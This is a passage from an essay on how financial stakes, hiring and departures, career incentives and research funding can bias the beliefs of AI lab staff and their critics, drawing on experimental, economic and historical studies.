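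This experiment could not show whether the auditors believed their own answers. To find out, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Participants worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company, and an agent for each. After giving public advice, each agent wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that. Private valuations still averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. Since the agents had a reason to be accurate and no client to please, they probably believed these figures.

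The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

Some agents earned a fixed $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for a reward from the client afterwards. The pay scheme had no significant effect on their private valuations, but with about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, and only a few dollars at stake, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Even the agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients, which shows that people can become biased towards a client without any financial reason.

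In a third experiment, every agent received the fixed fee. Some chatted with their clients beforehand and others never met them, which made no significant difference either. Of these agents, 57 percent bet that their private valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 percent were right.

### Bankers and their own houses

These experiments lasted about an hour, whereas a career can depend on a belief for decades. The American housing bubble is a better guide to how such a long-term stake affects judgment. House prices in twenty metropolitan areas doubled on average between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by 2011. Banks had encouraged the boom through securitisation, bundling mortgages into securities and selling them to investors. Many people later concluded that the bankers had known what was coming and hidden it, and the official inquiry wrote that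 "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by examining the homes that bankers bought for themselves. A manager who expects a crash may keep selling mortgage securities to earn a bonus, but has good reason not to buy a second home. The economists took names from the attendance list of a securitisation conference held in Las Vegas in early 2006 and used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers outside property law. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and probably also received large bonuses, so a difference between them and the managers is less likely to come from income alone.

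If the managers knew about the bubble, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead they increased their exposure to housing, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive houses. They did this more in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Over the decade, their property dealings did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. They also sold many of their boom-time purchases between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

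If the managers had been hiding what they knew, their own purchases would likely have differed from their advice to customers. The purchases matched the advice, so the managers probably shared the mistaken belief that helped them sell. Their honesty would not have protected a customer who relied on that advice, and a rule against lying would not have stopped them from giving it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although such bets were expensive and unreliable. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own housing choices are weak evidence of what they thought about subprime loans. The test measures the average manager, so a few may have known the truth. Most importantly, the results do not explain why the managers were wrong. Their pay may have distorted their beliefs,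 or perhaps nobody could have recognised the bubble from the information available.

In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported some evidence against that last possibility: property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. The lawyers knew the property market well but worked outside securitisation, so perhaps a careful observer could have seen more than the managers did. But the lawyers had a stake too, because they also earn more during a property boom.

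### How denial spreads

Cheng and colleagues mention wishful thinking that spreads from one person to another as a possible cause of the bubble, and refer to a model that the economist Roland Bénabou published in 2013. In that model, people receive news about a shared project and decide whether to accept it. Each then either works on the project or stops. The eventual payoff to person *i* is:

*Uᵢ = θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)ē]*

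Here *θ* is the value of the project, which may be negative. The person's own effort, *eᵢ*, is 1 for working and 0 for stopping, and *ē* is the average effort of everyone else. The number *α* is the share of the payoff that depends on the person's own effort. While they wait for the outcome, people enjoy good expectations and suffer from bad ones, which gives them a reason to deny bad news.

Suppose *θ* is 10 if the project is sound and −10 if it is not, and *α* is 0.2. A person who accepts bad news about the project stops working. If everyone else accepts it too, the project ends and the person expects 0. Someone who denies the news expects 10, so denial raises expectations by 10 points.

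If everyone else denies the news and carries on, a person who accepts it and stops still suffers from the others' work, and expects 0.8 × −10, or −8. A person who denies it again expects 10, but that is now 18 points better than accepting it, because other people's denial has made the truth more painful.

Denial also keeps the person working on a bad project, which adds 2 points to their own loss, and the effort adds, say, another point. If each point of better expectations is worth 0.2 points while the person waits, denial is worth 2 points among realists and 3.6 among deniers. The added loss is 3 points in either group, so the same person will accept the same news among realists and deny it among deniers. Either group can stay as it is indefinitely.

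The opposite happens if other people's denial is helpful. Suppose the bad news is only that the project is worth 4 points instead of 10. A person who stops while the others carry on can now expect 3.2 points from the others' work. Denial raises expectations by 6.8 points, compared with 10 if the others had stopped, so it becomes less tempting as more people do it. Bénabou concluded that denial is contagious when it harms others and limits itself when it benefits them. In a hierarchy, it tends to spread downwards, because managers' decisions affect their staff more than the staff's decisions affect them. His full model also allows for people who know they tend to forget bad news and therefore trust their own optimism less.

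A frontier lab meets several of these conditions. Employees share the company's fortunes, and each has little influence over them. If a capability warning is correct and the lab's approach is about to stall, colleagues who ignore the warning will spend more money on a method that no longer works. If a safety warning is correct, they will build something more dangerous. In both cases, their denial makes the bad outcome worse for coworkers who believe the warning. The evidence, especially about future systems, is often ambiguous enough to deny.

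The model fits AI employees less exactly because they can leave. An employee who doubts the approach can resign and sell any shares, avoiding most of the financial loss, but resigning would not protect them from an AI system that nobody can control. Under the model, employees therefore have a stronger reason to deny safety warnings than capability warnings, but the public has the same reason, since it would suffer from the same disaster.

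The model also does not account for people who accept the bad news and carry on. Dario Amodei, for example, runs a company that builds the kind of AI agents he warns about. He may continue because he thinks others would build them less carefully, which does not require denial. Collective denial better explains a lab where nobody mentions the danger than one whose chief executive talks about it in public.

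### What lab staff have at stake

These studies tested students, auditors, hired agents and bankers, so applying the results to AI researchers is an inference. The financial stakes in AI are larger than in the experiments. Frontier labs pay many employees partly in shares or similar rights. Anthropic sold its shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). An employee with 10,000 shares would have gained more than $370,000 on paper in about two weeks.

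An employee who owns shares in the company has an obvious reason to hope that capability warnings are wrong. The incentive is less clear for safety warnings, because a new law or a delayed release could lower the share price, but a serious accident could lower it much further, and the employee might be among the victims. Someone who holds shares for decades therefore has more reason to take a safety warning seriously than someone who plans to sell next spring.

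Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The pledges greatly reduce what the founders personally stand to gain, but a founder with $10 billion in shares would still keep $2 billion. The amount available for charity would depend on the share price, so a founder who cares about the charity may want the company to succeed just as much as before. Fortune also reported that the founders can give the shares away without losing their voting control.

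In experiments by Moore and colleagues, hired agents favoured their clients even when they were paid a fixed fee. If the same is true in AI, an engineer who owns no shares could still be biased towards the company, and selling shares or giving them away would not fully remove the bias.

Bias may also be weaker in a lab than in these experiments. The students in the lawsuit experiment received one verdict, at the end, while an engineer who overestimates a training method may find out within days that it doesn't work. Such feedback doesn't help much in judging whether a future model will stay under control, because the answer may come only after the decision.

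The housing study suggests a way to investigate lab staff directly. If employees privately expect their approach to stall, they should sell more of their shares, when free to do so, than employees of comparable companies. The evidence would be imperfect, since anyone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some shares, whatever they expect. It would also reveal little about their views on safety, because people who expect a catastrophe might hold their shares, sell them, or not care about money.

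### The critics' stakes

Critics of AI may have money at stake as well as their reputations. An author whose book predicts that deep learning will fail may lose readers if it succeeds, and a group that campaigns against AI risk needs donors who are worried about it. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, teachers and students from a Boston University laboratory, argued that livelihoods and status also influence academics, writers and artists. Chatbots have made it harder for professors to set and mark essays, and freelance writers and illustrators are losing commissions. These groups also owe their standing to skills that AI may make cheap and abundant. Kumar and colleagues add that opposition to AI has become a mark of moral seriousness in some circles, so people who have lost nothing may join in to show which side they are on.

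According to Kumar and colleagues, critics with such motives often give information that is accurate but incomplete. For example, critics point out that a chatbot query uses about ten times as much electricity as a Google search did in 2019. Both amounts are tiny, according to the essay, which puts a year of heavy chatbot use at about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does.

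The essay is less convincing about what causes the incomplete arguments. It notes that data centres had existed for decades, and that environmental complaints became common only after people grew angry with AI for other reasons. But the industry's plans for growth also changed, and the essay reports a projection that AI's environmental impact will double or triple within five years, which might worry people with no stake. Like the AI researchers, these critics didn't get their stakes at random, and many of them probably disliked the technology industry before it threatened their work.

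Kumar and colleagues admit that a professor threatened by chatbots may also know more than anyone else about their effects on education. The same is true of engineers. The people who know most about a technology often have the most to gain or lose from it, so excluding everyone with a stake would also exclude much of the expertise.

The critics' interests also conflict with one another. An illustrator who competes with image generators has a motive to believe warnings that AI will never do the job well, while an organisation that raises money to prevent an AI takeover has a motive to believe AI will become extremely capable. On capability, the organisation's interest is closer to that of a lab's shareholders than to the illustrator's.

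There is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between what insiders and critics believe. Splitting the difference would have worked well in the experiments of Moore and colleagues, where the average of the buyers' and sellers' agents' estimates was $13.7 million in the second experiment and $13.9 million in the third, very close to the professors' $14 million. But the experimenters had given the two sides opposite interests of about equal strength, and an engineer's shares and an illustrator's lost commissions do not balance in this way.

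## How careers and selection produce agreement

A lab can end up with mostly people who are confident in its methods, even if no stake has distorted anyone's judgment. Suppose 1,000 researchers disagree about an approach. Half believe it will keep improving, and half doubt it. Labs that use the approach attract 60 percent of the believers and 20 percent of the doubters, so they start with 300 believers and 100 doubters. Each year 5 percent of the believers leave, along with 25 percent of the doubters, who may be tired of arguing. After three years about 257 believers and 42 doubters remain, and the share of believers has risen from 75 to 86 percent.

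Nobody has changed their mind. If those who left went to universities and other employers, about 35 percent of the researchers outside the labs are now believers, and the profession is still evenly divided. A survey would find a gap of about 51 points between insiders and outsiders. This gap is a selection effect, a pattern of belief that comes from who joins and leaves a group, though a critic might attribute it to money.

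The majority can then make individuals more confident. A new employee who asks ten colleagues about the approach will hear eight or nine favourable answers. Ten independent judgments like that would be strong evidence. But if people join and leave at the same rates whether or not the approach works, the employee would have heard the same answers either way, so the answers are no evidence that it works (the likelihood ratio is 1). An employee who gains confidence from them has made a statistical mistake, which can happen without wishful thinking or a financial motive.

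Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, describe a way to separate selection from changed minds. They wanted to know whether the topics of English-language novels changed because writers changed or because new writers replaced old ones, and they adapted an equation from evolutionary biology. Applied to a lab, it reads:

*RΔp = i(pₙ − p) − e(pₗ − p) + rd*

Here *p* is the share of believers among staff at the start of the year, *pₙ* is their share among newcomers, and *pₗ* is their share among leavers. The ratios *i*, *e* and *r* are the numbers of newcomers, leavers and stayers, each divided by the number of staff at the start. *R* is the number of staff at the end divided by the number at the start, and *d* is the average change among stayers.

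In one year, the lab with 300 believers among 400 staff might lose 15 believers and 25 doubters, hire 40 people, 34 of them believers, and win over nine of the remaining doubters. It would then have 328 believers, or 82 percent, a rise of 7 points. Hiring adds 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.75), or 1 point, departures add 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.375), or 3.75 points, and the nine converts add 2.25 points. Selection, through hiring and departures, therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the rise.

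To separate the three terms in a real lab, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before they join, every year while they stay, and after they leave. Neither a single survey nor a series of anonymous ones can do this. The researchers would also need to follow similar people who never joined, because staff who grow more confident may be responding to results that impressed everybody. Even then, they would miss anyone who persuaded themselves that the approach was right before applying.

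### Skills, reviewers and benchmarks

Careers can make doubters more likely to leave, or keep them quiet if they stay. The simplest reason is that expertise in one approach may be worth little outside it. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based partly on 45 interviews, describes training large networks as a matter of intuition, trial and error, and unwritten knowledge. If another approach took over, knowledge that someone had spent ten years acquiring would lose much of its value.

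Speech recognition offers an earlier example. Linguists who favoured theory dismissed hidden Markov models, which learn statistical patterns from recordings, as "dumb engineering". This account comes from John Makhoul, who helped build the models and so was on the winning side. The linguists had expertise to protect, but they also had a reasonable argument, because computers were then too slow and recordings too scarce for the models to work well.

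Hiring and review add to the effect when people who share an approach judge each other. The expert-systems advocate Edward Feigenbaum recalled that outsiders saw DARPA as divided into an "in" group and an "out" group, and that a student of Newell, Simon or Minsky was in. Review can have this effect even when every reviewer is fair. A panel of three reviewers picked at random from a field split evenly between believers and doubters will have no doubters about 12 percent of the time. If 86 percent of the field are believers, the figure rises to 64 percent. Without a doubter on the panel, an objection that any doubter would have raised goes unmentioned.

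Reviewers also teach people what to write. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who described *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* as criticism "by us, against us", gave examples from their own careers. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers take equations as a sign of depth. Steinhardt admitted that a theoretical discussion in one of his papers had limited relevance to the paper's algorithm. Lipton and Steinhardt tentatively suggested that the field had grown faster than its supply of reviewers, and that citations, attention and chances to start a company rewarded the wrong things.

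Lipton and Steinhardt took most of their examples from established researchers, because students who were singled out might face consequences and could not reply on equal terms. They evidently thought criticism could hurt a junior career. They criticized how people wrote papers and ran experiments, which is easier for a community to accept than the claim that its whole approach will fail.

Benchmarks at first protected the field from all this, because a test score doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Koch and Peterson recount how DARPA, frustrated with speech recognition, began to hold contests in which programs transcribed recordings that were new to them. In 1987 a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams competing, it won decisively, and together the two results did more to settle the dispute than years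 of argument had.

Problems began later, when a paper almost had to report a top score to be published. A doctoral student might have an 80 percent chance of slightly improving the best existing method within a year, and a 10 percent chance of building a rival that beats it within four. Even a student who thinks the rival is the better idea has good reason to work on the small improvement. Koch and Peterson argue that many such choices helped to produce an "epistemic monoculture", a research community with one main line of work and one measure of merit.

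A count of papers on five approaches, among 90,000 published at leading venues between 1993 and 2018, found that work on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level in a fast-growing field. The count alone doesn't show conformity, because researchers would also have moved if deep learning was simply better, and only neural networks could take full advantage of graphics processors and very large datasets. The interviews are stronger evidence. A principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computation "the path of least resistance", since some improvement was guaranteed and an intellectual breakthrough was not. The scientist still saw the alternative clearly, so people can all work on the same approach without all believing in it.

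Judging methods by a single measure also affects which warnings people notice. Machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced those plots. The tables don't show whether Gary Marcus is right to complain that deep learning needs too much data, or whether anyone can explain a network's answers. A researcher who reads them all day may therefore never have to consider either warning.

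The scores can mislead even about accuracy. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work from 2018 that re-examined a series of advances in language modelling. Their inventors had credited the advances to new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

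The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die". The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Of 12,935 leading researchers, 452 had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the economists used software to find articles on closely related topics by any author. They treated each set of articles as a subfield and compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 built the same way around similar papers by leading researchers who were still alive.

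After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Since co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, total output rose slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. (Sobchuk and Beheim misread this as the subfields collapsing.) The extra papers were unusually good, judging by citations. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 38 percent among the most cited 1 percent, but did not rise among the least cited quarter.

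Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They wrote about the subfield's central topics but drew on different and more recent literature, and the increase came almost entirely from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. Few of the stars had held posts that would have let them keep these people out. Only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Newcomers' papers rose by about 13 percent after the death of a highly cited star but by only about 4 percent after the death of a less cited one, so Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The star's former co-authors may also have held newcomers back, since there was no detectable rise where relatively many of them sat on grant panels. These last comparisons are correlations, and several are statistically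 weak.

So a field can miss good ideas even if its leader never rejects a paper, because people with other ideas stay away. The study doesn't show that the stars had been wrong, since the newcomers mostly added to earlier work without overturning it. Its results also may not apply to AI. Azoulay and colleagues caution against extending them to sciences with very large teams and expensive equipment, and frontier labs have both. A lab whose chief scientist died would keep its computers, managers and customers, so the death might open less room for newcomers.

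In 1978, David Hull and two colleagues tested Planck's remark about ageing opponents on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among those who had accepted evolution by 1869, age had no bearing on how quickly they did so. The few who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average, so Planck's remark fit only this small group.

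Geologists who accepted that continents move fit the remark even less well. In a study of 96 North American earth scientists, Peter Messeri found that those who had accepted the idea by 1963, when most colleagues still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap narrowed and then reversed after 1966, when strong evidence appeared and the idea became respectable. Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that older scientists could risk holding unorthodox views because their jobs were secure. If the fear of losing hard-won skills were the main obstacle, the oldest scientists should have been the last to accept the idea.

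Some evidence points the other way. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that scientists early in their careers were more likely to try out new ideas, as Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports. But young researchers can use a fashionable new technique without annoying anyone. Warning that the lab's whole approach is unsound is more like supporting an idea that senior colleagues consider absurd, which may lose them a job. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, was 75 and had little left to lose professionally.

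### Leaving and joining over safety

Several people with more of their careers ahead of them have since left labs over safety. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached general AI. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other crises. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September.

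Leike and Kokotajlo blamed their employer, Adler was worried about the whole industry's speed, and Sharma's letter covered much besides AI. But each departure lowers the average level of worry among the company's staff without anyone changing their mind, unless the company hires equally worried replacements.

Nobody can tell from a handful of letters how large this effect is. Measuring it requires comparing how often worried staff leave with how often everyone else does, and people who leave for better pay seldom publish their reasons. Some who leave over safety also stay silent, in some cases because their contracts restrict what they can say. Doubts about capability can also lead people to leave. Yann LeCun left Meta to pursue a different kind of system after arguing for years that language models would not reach human-level intelligence.

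Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. In Sobchuk and Beheim's equation, he would count as a leaver at OpenAI and a newcomer at Anthropic, but his move would make no difference to the result for the frontier labs taken together. Moves like his can raise the average level of worry at one lab and lower it at another without changing the industry's average.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted more attention to safety, and it has recruited many people who consider advanced AI dangerous. But a person needs more than worry to take a job there. Suppose that of 100 worried researchers, 50 think that a careful lab at the frontier makes the world safer, and 50 think that it speeds up a dangerous race. If only the first 50 apply, everyone hired will be worried about AI and will also believe that the company's work reduces the danger. The staff's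 worry may impress outsiders, but hiring has filtered out the people most likely to dispute that the work reduces the danger.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful systems, said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for general AI. When he left in October 2024, he said he was leaving partly to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day with its people, and he expected that some bias had affected his own analysis. This is unusual, because most people in the experiments on lawsuits and hired agents thought they had largely escaped bias.

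### The defence of commitment

A community that dropped its approach at every sign of trouble would never find out what the approach could do. Kuhn gives the example that, for sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed movement of the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most astronomers kept it, giving the anomaly less weight than it seemed to warrant. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was right and the earlier calculations were wrong.

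The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended a different kind of commitment in 1990. He asked how a community should divide its work between rival approaches, and noticed that people who each sought only the truth might never choose the best division. Suppose ten teams face a problem that exactly one of two approaches can solve. Approach A has a 70 percent chance of being right, and B has a 30 percent chance. If *n* teams work on the right approach, they will succeed with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so one team has a 50 percent chance and ten have a 91 percent chance.

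If every team picks the likelier approach, all ten work on A, and the chance of a solution is 0.7 × 0.91, or 64 percent. With six teams on A and four on B, it is 84 percent. Teams that care only about winning credit come close to that figure without anyone directing them. When eight work on A and two on B, each A team has a 7.8 percent chance of being the winner. It would have 7.5 percent if it moved to B, so it stays, and the community has an 82 percent chance of success. Ambition looks like a source of error in one person, but here it raises the group's chance of success from 64 to 82 percent.

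Koch and Peterson make a third argument, though with reservations. By agreeing on one measure and one family of methods, AI researchers could skip slow debates about theory, compare results at once and train newcomers quickly. Before the 1980s, researchers had great freedom to explore but used much of it for quarrels between schools. Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021, and the mathematical results of 2026 have strengthened the case for concentration.

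Kitcher's reasoning also limits that case, because the best division of teams kept four in ten on the approach that would probably fail. Neural networks once looked likely to fail too. If every career in a field has to start from the current best method, few people are left to work on the next one.

These defences justify working on an approach, which doesn't require certainty that it will succeed. A team can work on approach A for years while telling anyone who asks that the approach has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The benefit of dividing labour among approaches doesn't excuse the team for saying 5 percent instead. The defences also assume that a failed approach wastes only the time and money spent on it. That is a fair assumption when a capability warning comes true. But if a safety warning comes true, people who never agreed to the bet may be harmed, and a second team's work on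 a safer approach doesn't undo that harm.

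## How funding shapes what is studied and published

A funding effect is a statistical link between who pays for research and what that research studies or concludes. The published record can favour sponsors even if every scientist judges the evidence fairly and makes no false statements, because sponsors can influence research before anyone collects data and again after the work is finished.

Funding may first influence which questions are studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by food companies. Forty percent of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and only 10 percent looked at highly processed food. The research on exercise may have been excellent, but someone who read only this research would get a distorted idea of why people become obese. Sponsors can also affect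 the design of a study. The same article cites a 2006 overview that found that most company-funded drug trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, with another of the sponsor's drugs, or with a different dose of the same one. A drug can do well in such a trial and still be worse than a competitor's.

Researchers then interpret their results, and one honest researcher may call a small benefit promising while another calls it negligible. Finally, somebody decides what to release. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that a German laboratory owned by the cigarette maker Philip Morris found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke smokers inhale. The company did not publish those studies. Readers who check the design and reasoning of a published paper still can't see which questions the sponsor declined to fund or which results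 it kept back.

### Drug trials and reviews of passive smoking

Medicine has the best measurements of the funding effect because most clinical trial reports name their funder and many trials address similar questions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared results on harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

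The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). Lundh and his colleagues concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks don't detect. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), they listed the framing of questions, selective reporting and "spin" among the possible causes.

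Part of the difference may not come from bias, because a company that pays for large trials only when a drug has done well in early tests should succeed more often than other sponsors. That would not explain why the conclusions matched the results less well, though. Selective publication could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose a company runs 100 sound studies, 50 of which favour its product, and publishes all 50 of those but only 29 of the others. Of the 79 published studies, 63 percent are favourable, which is 1.27 times the true share. Because each study is sound, checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

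The gap was far larger in research on tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking is not harmful. Those 29 made up 94 percent of all reviews by such authors, according to Media Awareness Project's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a copy of a medical news report, which implies that they wrote 31 reviews in total and that only two found harm. Of the other 75 reviews, ten (13 percent) found no harm.

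The odds of a "no harm" verdict were 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero put the ratio at 88.4, with a wide confidence interval of 16 to 477. None of the other factors predicted the verdict. In terms of probability rather than odds, authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

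When authors nearly always reach the same verdict, one more paper reaching it adds little evidence. They were also mostly wrong, since the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1986 that passive smoking causes disease. The drug trials have no comparable answer to check against. The tobacco figures do not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies' lawyers helped choose which projects to fund and may have picked scientists who already agreed with them.

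In some cases the tobacco industry interfered directly. Bero describes a Japanese study meant to discredit an influential 1981 finding that linked passive smoking to lung cancer. A law firm that represented tobacco companies managed the project, and an industry consultant published it as sole author. One of the Japanese investigators, who had not known about the publication, still had the original data. He reported that the published analysis left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that including it changed the conclusion.

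AI companies may not behave like tobacco companies, which spent decades denying the dangers of their products. Several AI companies publicise the dangers of theirs. Outsiders learned how the tobacco industry worked mainly because lawsuits forced it to release millions of internal documents. Most other industries have never had to release so many.

### Studies of industry money in AI and social media research

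Military agencies such as DARPA once paid for much of AI research, including work on expert systems, and companies now pay for a growing part of it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the acknowledgements to identify funders. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures probably understate the industry's role, because a paper by salaried Google employees may list no funder and so count as unfunded.

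Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Part of this gap may reflect usefulness, since companies release tools that other researchers cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's software for building neural networks. Funding also explains only about 1.8 percent of the variance in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas give 13.3 percent because they interpret a correlation of 0.133 as the share of variance without squaring it.

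The claim that 12 percent of industry-funded papers are highly cited, against 4 percent of papers with other funding, is misleading. It seems to rest on the h-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. Of 4,801 industry-funded papers, 570 had at least 570 citations, which is 12 percent. Of 25,190 papers with other funding, 893 had at least 893 citations, which is 4 percent. The citation threshold was higher for the second group, so the percentages are not comparable.

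The study also describes industry-funded research as insular, because it cites other industry-funded work about 2 percentage points more than average. But the tendency to cite similarly funded work was even stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none. Industry-funded papers cited work that was only about three months newer on average than the work unfunded papers cited (4.79 years old, compared with 5.03). None of these measures shows whether a paper's findings are right.

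In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from a neighbouring field, published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Under the journals' own rules on how far back disclosure must go, 49 percent of the papers had a tie that should have been disclosed, but only 20 percent disclosed any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie.

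Having written a paper with a company's employee counts as a tie, even if the new paper is about a rival's platform, so the 49 percent does not mean that companies paid for half the research. But the search also missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with journal editors' published CVs, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

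Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The food companies' interest in exercise similarly draws attention to what customers do and away from the product. The study can't show whether companies changed scientists' choice of topics or supported scientists who already preferred those topics. It also did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies.

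In an earlier essay, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) come closer to charging that findings are biased. They argue from examples, most of them about social media. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit as statistically significant if its *p*-value was below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than one time in ten. In another project, Meta and outside academics found that leaving its platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The *p*-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

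A study that tests many outcomes does need to correct for multiple comparisons, or some results will look significant by chance. Two studies chosen as illustrations can't show how common the practice is. The research on AI shows differences in citations and the research on social media shows a difference in topics, but none of these three works demonstrates biased findings.

Researchers could apply Barnes and Bero's test to AI research by collecting many papers on one question, such as whether a type of safeguard prevents misuse, and comparing the conclusions of authors with and without industry ties. Finding enough independent authors might be difficult. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work finding that 59 percent of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

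### Google's review of sensitive papers

A company that controls what its scientists publish can keep a warning from being published even when its staff believe it. Outsiders may then wrongly conclude that the staff have no doubts.

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review for research papers, Reuters reported (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, Insurance Journal, 2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

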